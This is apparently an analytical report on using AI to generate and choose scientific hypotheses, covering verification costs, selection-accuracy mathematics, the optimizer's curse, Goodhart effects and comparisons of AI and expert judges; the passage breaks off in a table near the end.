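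Google DeepMind wants governments to pay for more laboratory capacity, including automated laboratories. It concedes that automated laboratories suit only some fields, are expensive and are still at an early stage. They can run overnight without staff, but cells grow and chemicals react no faster in them.

More laboratories would help, but existing ones can also get more useful results by testing better candidates, whoever picks them. In another of Google DeepMind's examples, Gary Peltz at Stanford University picked two existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. This is poor evidence about who picks better, because it covers only five drugs and the system's own developer chose to publish it.

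### Why firms might stop checking

In the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, work piled up waiting for review. A firm could also let the work through unchecked. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that competition will push firms to do this increasingly often.

Catalini and colleagues compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verification falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience and on how long the consequences take to appear. As the gap widens, more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. They call this the "Runaway Risk Zone". They expect automation to be safe and productive where verification is still affordable.

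A firm may find it profitable to skip verification because other people bear much of the harm. Suppose a program is worth 100 to a firm, costs 1 to produce with AI and costs 60 to check. An unchecked program has a 5% chance of causing harm of 2,000, of which the firm would have to pay a tenth. The firm earns 39 if it checks, assuming the check catches every fault, and 89 if it doesn't (99 minus an expected 10 for its share of the harm). It therefore skips the check, even though the total expected harm is 100 and society as a whole can expect a net loss of 1. If the firm had to pay for all the harm, it would check.

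In this example, cheaper production doesn't change whether checking pays, because the firm compares 60 with 10 whatever the program cost to write. It does make less valuable programs worth writing. A program worth 50 now earns the firm 39 if it goes unchecked, though it would lose 11 if the firm paid for the check. When programs cost 45 to write, the firm wouldn't have written this one. Harjot Gill, the head of a company that sells AI code review, describes a similar change in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026). He says that product managers used to decide what was worth building before anyone wrote code, because engineering time was expensive, and he thinks this filter has gone.

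Catalini and colleagues conclude that keeping a human in the loop is unstable, for reasons beyond competition. People learn to check work by doing simpler versions of it, so firms that automate junior jobs train fewer future experts. Today's experts also record what they know in forms that can train the systems that replace them. Both claims are plausible, but they are theoretical predictions, and the paper does not measure either trend.

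Chen and Stratton found that firms moved people into review when the pressure rose, which counts somewhat against the prediction about firms. The conflict with the theory may be small, because a company whose own product breaks loses customers. It therefore bears more of the harm than the firm in the example, and the theory predicts that such a firm will check more carefully. The temptation to approve work without checking it may also grow. In simulations that Woodruff reports from the November version, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. Woodruff worries that managers will pursue the larger increase by approving changes automatically, which would shorten measured approval times as much as better review would.

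### Whether checking stays human and expensive

Catalini and colleagues' argument depends on verification remaining a human task, or at least on AI being a poor substitute for human reviewers. Firms are already trying to use AI for this work. Kerner reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. Gill's company sponsored the survey, so the figure may be high. In Chen and Stratton's data, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

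Neither figure shows how well AI review catches errors. If it catches most of them, the cost of checking is falling and the bottleneck may ease. If it doesn't, the firms are deploying work that nobody has really verified, as Catalini and colleagues predict. Kerner reports that only 14% of respondents said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code, which gives some reason for concern. Settling the question would require planting known errors in code and counting how many each kind of reviewer finds.

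Catalini and colleagues object to AI review mainly because the checking system may share the blind spots of the system that produced the work. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20% still get through, and the second review only makes people more confident. This is a good objection to replacing engineers with a copy of the model that wrote the code. It is a weaker objection to using a different system, or to adding AI review while keeping the engineers, because even a flawed extra check finds some errors unless its blind spots are identical to those of the existing checks. People who trained together also share blind spots, so human review has a milder form of the same problem.

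Even experts today use some AI output without checking it. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests. They may have checked other answers outside the chat, and many answers probably needed no check. They followed up more often when a request called for more scientific expertise, as one would expect if they were rationing their checking.

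Firms can also reduce the work of human checking by doing it earlier, when there is less to read. *Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory* (Cate, 2026) describes a team whose AI agents produce about 50 pull requests a day. For large features, a person reviews a written specification before the agents start. The specification is much shorter than the code, and mistakes are easier to fix at that stage. But agents can write faulty code from a sound specification, so the team still needs another way to catch those faults.

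The assumption therefore seems too strong for software, where automatic tests and AI reviewers can take over at least some of the work. It is more plausible for the laboratory, but only partly because people are slow. An AI reviewer might read all 1,000 hypotheses in an hour, but the bacteria would take as long to grow as before. The laboratory could still run only one test, so most of the benefit of having the other 999 hypotheses would depend on how well a person or system chose which one to test.

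## How much can be gained by choosing from many candidates

Suppose each of the laboratory's hypotheses has a true value that nobody knows before a test. The average value is 0, and values are measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. If the values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about one hypothesis in six has a value above 1, and about one in 44 above 2.

A random pick then has an expected value of 0. A perfect judge who picks the best of n hypotheses gets the expected maximum of n draws, written m(n). This maximum is 1.54 for 10 hypotheses, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

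Real judges make errors. Selection accuracy, r, is the correlation between a judge's scores and the true values. If the scores are also in standard deviations, the best guess at a hypothesis's value is r times its score. The highest of n scores is m(n) on average, so the chosen hypothesis has an expected value of r × m(n).

| Candidates | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
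| 10 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.08 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.76 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.27 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 2.70 | 3.85 |

A judge with an accuracy of 0.7 choosing from 100 hypotheses does better than a judge with an accuracy of 0.5 choosing from 1,000 (1.76 against 1.62). The weaker judge would need about 2,700 hypotheses to do as well. For a judge with 1,000 hypotheses, raising accuracy from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as having about twelve times as many hypotheses.

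Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, reached a similar result with a more detailed model of drug discovery, in which good candidates are rare and companies filter them in stages. A change of 0.1 in the correlation between a screening test and results in patients could offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in brute-force screening power. They think this helps to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of research per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year. They hypothesise that a highly predictive test soon leads to good treatments, after which companies move on to diseases for which they only have worse tests. The model shows that a small loss of accuracy could have cancelled the gains in quantity, but it doesn't establish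 that this happened.

### A fixed amount of reading time

A judge with limited time can assess more candidates only by assessing each one less accurately, a trade-off the table leaves out. The laboratory's staff have about 1,000 minutes. Suppose each minute of reading gives an independent impression of a hypothesis, with an error variance of 10 (the true values have a variance of 1). Averaging the impressions from t minutes cuts the error variance to 10/t. If the staff divide their time equally among n hypotheses, each hypothesis gets 1,000/n minutes and the error variance is 0.01n.

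*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the formula for accuracy as r = 1/√(1 + v), where v is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the true values. The expected value of the chosen candidate is r times m(n), the expected value of the best of n candidates. With v = 0.01n, this is m(n)/√(1 + 0.01n).

| Hypotheses read | Minutes for each | Accuracy | Expected value of the pick |
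|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.95 | 1.47 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.82 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.71 | 1.77 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.58 | 1.59 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.98 |

On these assumptions, the best number of hypotheses to read is around 50, though anything from 30 to 100 comes within about 4% of the best result. Skimming all 1,000 to avoid missing the best hypothesis leads to a much poorer choice, worse even than reading ten at random with great care.

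The result depends on how quickly accuracy falls as reading time shrinks. Skimming 1,000 hypotheses for a minute each would beat reading 50 carefully if the one-minute readings had an accuracy above 0.57. At 0.57, the error variance would be about four times that of a 20-minute reading, instead of twenty times. One-minute readings could be that accurate if a minute is enough to spot most of the hopeless hypotheses and the other 19 add little. Some noise probably remains however long the head reads, since the Duke researchers gave the same idea quite different ratings a few weeks apart. That would favour reading more hypotheses for less time each.

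### Letting an AI system read first

An AI system can score all 1,000 hypotheses without using any of the staff's 1,000 minutes. Suppose its accuracy is only 0.5 and it passes its top 50 to the head, who reads each for 20 minutes.

The top 5% of the AI scores average 2.06, so the shortlisted hypotheses have an average value of half that, or 1.03. Their values still vary a good deal, with a standard deviation of 0.89. If the head's errors are independent of the AI system's, the hypothesis the head chooses from the shortlist will average about 1.56 more, or roughly 2.6. The hypothesis the AI system scores highest would average 1.62, and the head's choice from a random 50 would average 1.84. Doubling the staff's reading time without the AI filter would raise that 1.84 to only about 2.05.

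Even a poor filter helps. If the AI system's accuracy were 0.2, its own favourite would average only 0.65, but the head's choice from its shortlist would average about 2.2. The filter only has to produce a shortlist better than a random one, and the head can still reject most of that shortlist. Filtering does lose good hypotheses. With an accuracy of 0.5, the best of the 1,000 would reach the shortlist only about half the time, compared with 5% of the time in a random draw.

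The head and the AI system may make some of the same mistakes, for instance by overrating fashionable mechanisms. If the AI system makes every mistake the head makes, plus many of its own, the result falls only slightly, to about 2.5, because someone who reads for 20 minutes makes few mistakes. Shared errors lower the result more when the second judge is no better than the first. If the head's accuracy were also 0.5, the two together would reach about 1.9 with independent errors, but only 1.62 with identical errors, because the head would pick the AI system's top candidate. A skilled reader who defers to the AI ranking also gets 1.62, so a second judge helps only if they make their own assessment.

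### Candidates that resemble each other

All these figures assume the hypotheses are independent draws. If one system writes 1,000 variations on a few themes, they may succeed or fail together. Suppose any two values have a correlation of c. Each value is then the sum of a part shared by all the hypotheses, with variance c, and a part of its own, with variance 1 − c. Choosing among them can't improve the shared part, so a perfect judge's expected gain shrinks from m(n) to √(1 − c) × m(n).

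With c = 0.4, the best of 1,000 hypotheses is worth 2.51 on average, the same as the best of 100 independent ones. With c = 0.5, it is worth only as much as the best of about 56 independent ones. An imperfect judge loses even more if the errors stay as large as before, because the hypotheses are harder to tell apart. A judge whose accuracy was 0.5 on independent hypotheses would get about 1.0 from the 1,000 with c = 0.4, compared with 1.62 from 1,000 independent ones.

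Language models tend to produce similar ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared product ideas from people and from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. In 2021, before such tools were common, 50 business students had proposed products for college students that could sell for $50 or less, and the researchers drew 200 of these ideas at random. GPT-4 wrote 100 ideas from the same instructions and another 100 after seeing six successful ideas from earlier classes. For each idea, about 20 college-age Americans recruited online said how likely they were to buy the product.

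| | Students | GPT-4, instructions only | GPT-4, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Average purchase intent | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas among the top 40 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Average novelty rating | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Average similarity between ideas | 0.221 | 0.414 | 0.428 |

GPT-4 wrote 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas. Better writing doesn't seem to explain this, because rewriting the students' ideas in GPT-4's style barely changed their ratings. But GPT-4's ideas were much more alike than the students'. Terwiesch and colleagues measured similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then comparing the lists. A score of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. Most of the gap in similarity remained after an AI model rephrased all the ideas, so it reflects subject matter more than style.

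The figure of 0.414 should not be used as c in the formula, because it measures how similar the texts are, while c measures whether their values rise and fall together. Two desk organisers could have nearly identical descriptions and sell very differently. If similarity had greatly reduced the variation in value, the AI ideas should have had a narrower spread of purchase intent, but the spread was about the same in all three groups. This is only weak evidence that similarity did not reduce the variation, since noise in the ratings could hide a difference. When new raters judged the rewritten student ideas, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.53 with the original ones.

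A higher average can also make up for less variety. In the model with c = 0.4, a perfect judge's pick from 100 similar ideas scores 0.57 lower than the pick from 100 independent ones, so the similar ideas are the better pool if their average is more than 0.57 higher. With 1,000 of each, their average must be more than 0.73 higher. Variety therefore matters more as the pool grows. How much it matters also depends on what the chooser wants. The students and GPT-4 produced equal numbers of ideas that scored above the median on both novelty and purchase intent, so GPT-4's advantage was in ideas that people would buy but did not find especially new.

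Some methods made the AI ideas more varied. A mixed sample from four companies' models had a diversity score of 0.763, close to the students' 0.773. Asking one model to write for randomly generated people, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, raised its score from 0.679 to 0.757. Repeatedly asking for bolder ideas reduced variety, because many of the results shared features such as scents. Starting a fresh session for each idea produced even less variety.

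Generating more ideas also helped. As a pool of AI ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from each student idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478, with no sign of levelling off. But the hardest student idea to match remained far from anything the model wrote. The researchers compared no models newer than February 2025, so the exact scores are a poor guide to current systems. The study also does not establish how accurately AI can choose among the ideas.

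### Why the winner disappoints

The chosen candidate will usually turn out worse than its score, even if the judge has no bias. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows why. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and an analyst estimates each with an error that averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the option with the highest estimate will be worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

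The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. If the three true values are one unit apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by an average of 0.54. The 2006 paper gave this average as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. At three units apart, the disappointment nearly disappears.

The gap between the winner's score and its true value grows with the number of candidates. Suppose the true values of the laboratory's hypotheses follow a standard normal distribution, and an AI judge scores them by adding normally distributed noise. The judge's accuracy, r, is the correlation between its scores and the true values, here 0.5. If m(n) is the average highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, the winning score averages m(n)/r, while the winner's true value averages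 r × m(n). With 10 hypotheses, the winner scores about 3.1 and has a true value of about 0.8. With 1,000, it scores about 6.5 and has a true value of about 1.6. The larger pool still gives the laboratory a better hypothesis, but a funder who hears the score will be more disappointed.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected before seeing it. In the laboratory, this means multiplying each score by r², so 6.5 becomes 1.6. If all the scores are equally noisy, the correction makes the forecast unbiased without changing the order. If some are noisier than others, it can change the winner. Suppose one hypothesis scores 3 after a quick look with an accuracy of 0.5, and another scores 1.5 after a careful reading with an accuracy of 0.82. Their corrected scores are 0.75 and 1.0, so the laboratory should test the second.

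The correction requires some idea of how much the true values vary. The analyst can estimate this from the whole set of scores, a hierarchical approach that *The optimizer's curse* (2026) attributes to Smith and Winkler and to another paper published a year later. For example, if the scores have a variance of 4 and repeated scoring suggests an error variance of 3, the true values have a variance of about 1.

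Agreement between judges doesn't remove the winner's curse. If the head's errors are independent of the AI system's, the head's score for the hypothesis chosen from the AI shortlist is about 1.0 too high. If the AI system makes all the same errors as the head, the score is about 1.3 too high, because the shortlist already favours hypotheses that the head overrates.

### When extra search makes the pick worse

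A larger pool always helps a judge whose accuracy stays the same if its errors are normally distributed, but it may not if the scoring system occasionally makes an enormous error. Suppose the AI judge with an accuracy of 0.5 gives about one hypothesis in 1,000 a huge score of random size, perhaps because of an odd phrase. Whenever the pool contains such a hypothesis, the judge picks it, even though the hypothesis has an expected value of 0.

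With 10 hypotheses, a freak score is rare and the pick is worth 0.76 on average. With 100, it is worth 1.13. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one freak score, and the average falls to 0.60. With 10,000, the pick almost certainly has a freak score and is no better than a random one.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for errors independent of the true value. If the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare, and the true values have a sufficiently lighter tail, then as the cut-off rises, the selected candidates end up no better than average. If the errors have a light enough tail and there is no limit to how good a candidate can be, raising the cut-off keeps improving the selected candidates.

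High accuracy across the whole pool does not ensure that strict selection will pick good candidates. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors are tiny except for a few huge ones. The correlation between true and estimated values across the pool is above 0.9999. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected candidates rises, then drops sharply and eventually returns to the average of the whole pool. A laboratory that measured its AI judge's accuracy on a few hundred typical hypotheses could miss this problem.

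The same mathematics can also support searching through more candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the true values have a heavier tail than the errors, the score becomes an excellent guide to true value among the very top-scoring candidates. This could be the case in fields where a few ideas are worth thousands of times more than the rest. Both papers mostly assume that errors are unrelated to true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption and finds that the outcome also depends on how errors and true value are related.

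Kwa and colleagues examined two open models that score chatbot answers and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. That is mildly reassuring, but drug researchers have run into the problem when using docking programs to score how well each molecule in a huge virtual library fits a protein. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, found that the best scores improve steadily as libraries grow, but that molecules that score well because of flaws in the scoring increasingly fill the very top ranks.

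Larger libraries have still given better results. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* reports a search of 1.7 billion molecules for ones that block β-lactamase, an enzyme that helps bacteria resist antibiotics. The researchers tested 1,521 molecules and found twice the hit rate of an earlier search of 99 million, from which they had tested 44. The exact ratio is uncertain because hit rates became stable only after several hundred tests. Because the researchers tested so many molecules, a few misleadingly high scores did little harm. If the laboratory used its only test on the top-scoring hypothesis, one such score would waste it.

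A second judge provides much of the same protection. If the AI system shortlists 50 hypotheses and one has a freak score, that hypothesis takes up only one place. A head who reads it without seeing the score will probably reject it, and the expected value stays close to 2.6. This works only if whatever caused the freak score doesn't also mislead the head.

### Dividing a budget between writing and checking

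So far, writing hypotheses has been free and the laboratory has had one test. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, put a cost on both writing and checking. They model a system that generates candidates, checks them, keeps those that pass and retrains on what it has kept. If the system checks everything it writes and duplicates are rare, the expected number of new discoveries in a round is about

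budget / (cost of writing + cost of checking) × p × q

where p is the chance that a candidate is both valid and new, and q is the chance that the check recognises it.

Suppose the laboratory has a budget of 10,000, and each hypothesis costs 1 to write and 99 to check. It can then process 100 hypotheses. If p is 2% and q is 90%, it can expect 1.8 discoveries. Making the writing free would raise this only to 1.82, while halving the cost of a check would raise it to about 3.6. Avestimehr and colleagues conclude that when checking costs much more than writing, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how many candidates the system can check.

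Checks also need to become more accurate as the easy discoveries run out. As with the reader who had one good hypothesis in 1,000, false passes outnumber real finds once valid hypotheses are rare enough. Consider a check that passes 90% of valid new hypotheses and 1% of invalid ones. About 9% of the hypotheses it passes are wrong when 10% of all those tested are valid, rising to about 92% when only 0.1% are valid. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. It is worse in a system that retrains on whatever passes, because the system may then produce more of the same errors.

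The formula for the number of discoveries assumes that the laboratory checks every hypothesis it writes. Avestimehr and colleagues show that if the laboratory can write many hypotheses but check only some, there is no universal rule for dividing the budget, because the best split depends on how well the laboratory can rank hypotheses before checking them.

Suppose the laboratory can now check 50 hypotheses and counts one as worthwhile if its value is above 2, which is true of about 23 in every 1,000. If its ranking is useless, it can expect about one worthwhile hypothesis among the 50, whether it writes 50 or 1,000. With a ranking accuracy of 0.5, it can expect about 7 if it writes 1,000 and checks the top 50, and about 13 if it writes 10,000. The extra 9,000 are worth writing if they cost less than the six additional finds are worth. These figures assume independent hypotheses and no freak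 scores, so a laboratory that uses one model for both writing and ranking should expect fewer worthwhile hypotheses.

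## Whether people or AI systems pick better ideas

The benefit of a large pool of ideas depends heavily on how accurately the laboratory chooses among them, so it needs to know whether the laboratory's head or an AI judge chooses more accurately. Researchers have compared people and AI systems in two ways. Some check each judge's picks against later outcomes, such as whether a drug worked. Others check how often an AI judge agrees with experts.

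### Outcomes and agreement

Agreement with experts is easier to measure because nobody has to run an experiment. But it can't show that an AI judge is better than the experts, because every disagreement with them counts as a mistake, even when the AI judge is right.

Suppose experts compare 100 pairs of hypotheses and prefer the better one in 80, and AI judges are scored by how often they agree with the experts. One AI judge prefers the better hypothesis in 90 pairs: 75 that the experts got right and 15 that they got wrong. It agrees with the experts on those 75 and on 5 shared mistakes, so it scores 80%. A second gets only 70 pairs right, all among the experts' 80, and repeats all 20 of their mistakes. It scores 90%, although it is the worse judge. Even a judge that was never wrong would score 80%, compared with 100% for a perfect copy of the experts.

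An AI judge might agree with a panel more often than another expert does. That could mean it recognises good hypotheses, or only that it has learned what the panel likes.

Outcomes can distinguish between those explanations, but they take months to arrive and exist only for ideas that somebody tried. A good idea can also fail because the people who tried it made mistakes.

### Formulas, clinicians and research methods

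Psychologists compared human judgement with simple statistical formulas long before language models existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as who would do well in training or reoffend after prison. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in all but one study. William Grove and colleagues (2000) later reviewed 136 such studies. Formulas were clearly better in at least a third, clinicians were clearly better in at most a sixth, and there was little difference in the rest.

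A formula has the advantage of giving the same case the same score every time, and researchers can set its weights from past outcomes. Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. If it predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. Similarly, the laboratory's head might know that the bacterial strain a test needs died last week.

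Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) ran a modern version of Meehl's comparison in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of methods from AI research papers and asked which had done better on a set of standard tests. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs with known results and let it search earlier papers. On 1,585 later pairs, the system picked the winner 77% of the time. Models without this training did no better than guessing, even with the same search tool.

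Wen and colleagues also gave 45 pairs of ideas about language technology to 25 researchers, with five judging each pair. The majority of the five picked the winner in 22 pairs (48.9%), which is about chance, while the AI system picked it in 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the size of the gap is quite uncertain. Even the best researcher on each topic, chosen with hindsight, reached only 60%.

Under the normal model from the previous section, a judge with selection accuracy r has a 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π chance of preferring the better of two random candidates. A score of 64.4% then corresponds to an r of about 0.44, and 77% to about 0.75. These figures are only a rough guide to how the system would do in the laboratory, because each pair came from a single paper and published methods are not a random sample of ideas.

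The individual researchers agreed with their own majority 75.1% of the time, but five people flipping coins would agree with theirs about 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards the majority. The researchers' agreement is therefore weaker evidence that they knew something than it might seem.

### Choosing experiments in TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether AI models can direct a whole series of experiments. It uses eight problems in AI research, such as selecting data to train a language model. The person or model being tested decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI agent, the same one for everybody, writes the code, so the test doesn't reward programming skill. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one processor.

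The main measure compares how much computing a model and an expert need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared models with the best expert attempt on each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it was probably more efficient than the best experts, but eight problems are too few to say by how much. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

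This comparison disadvantages the model in one respect, because it sets the model's average against the best of several human attempts. But the problems suit AI systems, since each has a clear numerical score and the judge sees a version of it after every experiment. TasteVal therefore measures skill at improving a given score more than skill at choosing what to work on, and Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that it leaves out the choice of problem.

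When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop is not statistically significant. The 0.54 also understates how the model compares with people, because the experts had seen the scoring method.

Another objection is that the models succeeded without original ideas. A model that labelled 540 of their final submissions found no component that was new to the literature, but the experts' submissions contained none either. About 72% of them combined known components, 20% followed known recipes and 8% altered a component. The strongest experts handled chance better than Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

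One part of TasteVal comes closer to choosing among untested hypotheses. Models read a description of an experiment and the results of earlier ones, then predicted its score. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from simply repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. No people attempted this task, so it doesn't show whether people or models predict better.

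Such comparisons go out of date quickly. The frontier models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have grown more slowly, doubling about every 15 months, so the recent gains are mostly in how quickly models reach a good result.

### One case from drug research

In the search for drugs against liver scarring, Co-Scientist and Gary Peltz each chose among untested ideas, and Co-Scientist's picks did better. According to Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, the picks were targets, meaning proteins for a drug to act on. The team then tested existing drugs against Co-Scientist's three targets and Peltz's two.

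Both of Peltz's targets failed. One of Co-Scientist's three targets also failed, and its drug was toxic. The approved cancer drug vorinostat worked for the second target, and all three drugs worked for the third, a protein called BRD4. Four of Co-Scientist's five drugs therefore worked, but three of them act on the same protein, so those three are closer to one success than three.

Luck could easily produce this result. If two of the five targets were going to work and neither side had any skill at choosing, Co-Scientist's three picks would include both working targets 30% of the time. Peltz's two picks were also reasonable, since drugs against one of them had reduced scarring in mice.

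People influenced Co-Scientist's picks too. The researchers asked it only about changes in how cells switch genes on and off, and experts selected the three hypotheses from those it ranked highest, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. The case shows that an AI system can suggest useful targets that a specialist did not choose. To show that AI systems pick better in general, researchers would need many such comparisons, announced in advance and reported whatever the result.

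### How often AI agrees with researchers

Many research proposals have no known outcome, so researchers measure agreement instead. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. An AI system wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

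Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, close to chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for judgements the researcher felt strongly confident about. The final test uses only the 92 pairs in which a confident researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the test's answer on these pairs 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the answer 60% of the time, and the other models' scores were within the range that guessing could produce.

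The 77% measures agreement among people, so the gap doesn't show that the researchers knew which proposals would succeed. The figure also comes from pairs selected because people found them easy to tell apart. The laboratory's shortlist would contain many closer calls, and the researchers in this study hardly agreed on such pairs.

Some of the gap arises because the researchers and the models rewarded different things. The researchers were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. The models saw the same instructions but still gave this a lot of weight when two proposals answered the same question. On the 74 pairs that answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements while the models could not. A co-author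 replied that giving a model more time to reason was the fairer way to vary its effort. Fable 5's agreement with the researchers rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to the reported 60% at its highest.

These results date from August 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the best score may already be higher.

The recorded discussions show why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. More careful reading or a literature search could resolve these disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, which an experiment could settle. A further 21% came from the weight researchers gave to importance, novelty and practicality, and an experiment can't determine whose weights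 are right.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with whole research communities. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, and the researchers checked how closely these matched what the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. The comparison still measures agreement, so an excellent idea that everybody else overlooked would lower a model's score.

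### What happens to ratings when people try the ideas

Agreement with experts would be a good substitute for outcomes if experts' ratings predicted results well. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether they do, using ideas for research on language technology. Some ideas came from experts and some from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Expert reviewers had already scored the ideas. The study then randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper. Other reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

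| Average score out of 10 | Overall, before | Overall, after | Effectiveness, before | Effectiveness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas (19) | 4.60 | 3.97 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI ideas (24) | 5.38 | 3.41 | 6.00 | 4.13 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas higher than the human ideas before anyone tried them, and slightly lower afterwards. If each of the 181 reviews afterwards counts as a separate observation, the human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, though not on novelty. If each of the 43 ideas counts once, no difference between the two groups' final scores is significant. The second count is safer, because four or five reviews of the same project are little better than one as evidence of whether people or AI systems have better ideas in general. The AI ideas' scores also fell more than the human ideas' scores, and that difference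 is significant even when each idea counts once.

The laboratory can learn more from this result about reviewers than about current AI systems. In most cases, reviewers' first scores were only weakly related to the later ones. Among the AI ideas, those that reviewers first found most exciting even tended to score worse on excitement later. A panel that picked ideas by their first scores would have favoured the AI ideas and gained nothing from it. The later scores are still opinions, but the reviewers who gave them had experimental results to consider.

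Researchers may also rate the same idea differently the second time. Zhang and colleagues found a reliability of 0.59 when Duke researchers rated the same idea twice. At that reliability, even an AI judge that predicted each researcher's settled opinion exactly would correlate at only about 0.77 (the square root of 0.59) with a single rating.

Zhang and colleagues also adjusted an AI judge to match the first round of ratings more closely, which it did, and had it choose ideas for the second. The apparent improvement in the ideas disappeared after correcting for a change in how researchers rated the repeated idea. Zhang and colleagues interpret that change as a drift in the researchers' standards. The evidence for a general drift is weak, because the repeated idea's average score rose by only 0.44 points out of 10, which could easily be chance. It is much clearer that individual ratings are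 noisy, so an AI judge trained on one round of them will learn some of the noise.

### Replacing the human selector

AI can sometimes replace people in selecting ideas without making the results worse. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which this was true as long as people still wrote the instructions, and suggests that people contribute more by generating ideas than by evaluating them.

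*Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which the task was to reproduce a picture of an animal in computer code over 15 rounds. In each round, a selector kept either the latest version or the previous one, an instructor described what to change, and an AI model wrote the code. Other people then rated how closely the results resembled the original picture.

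| Instructor | Selector | Average rating, last three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 2.70 |
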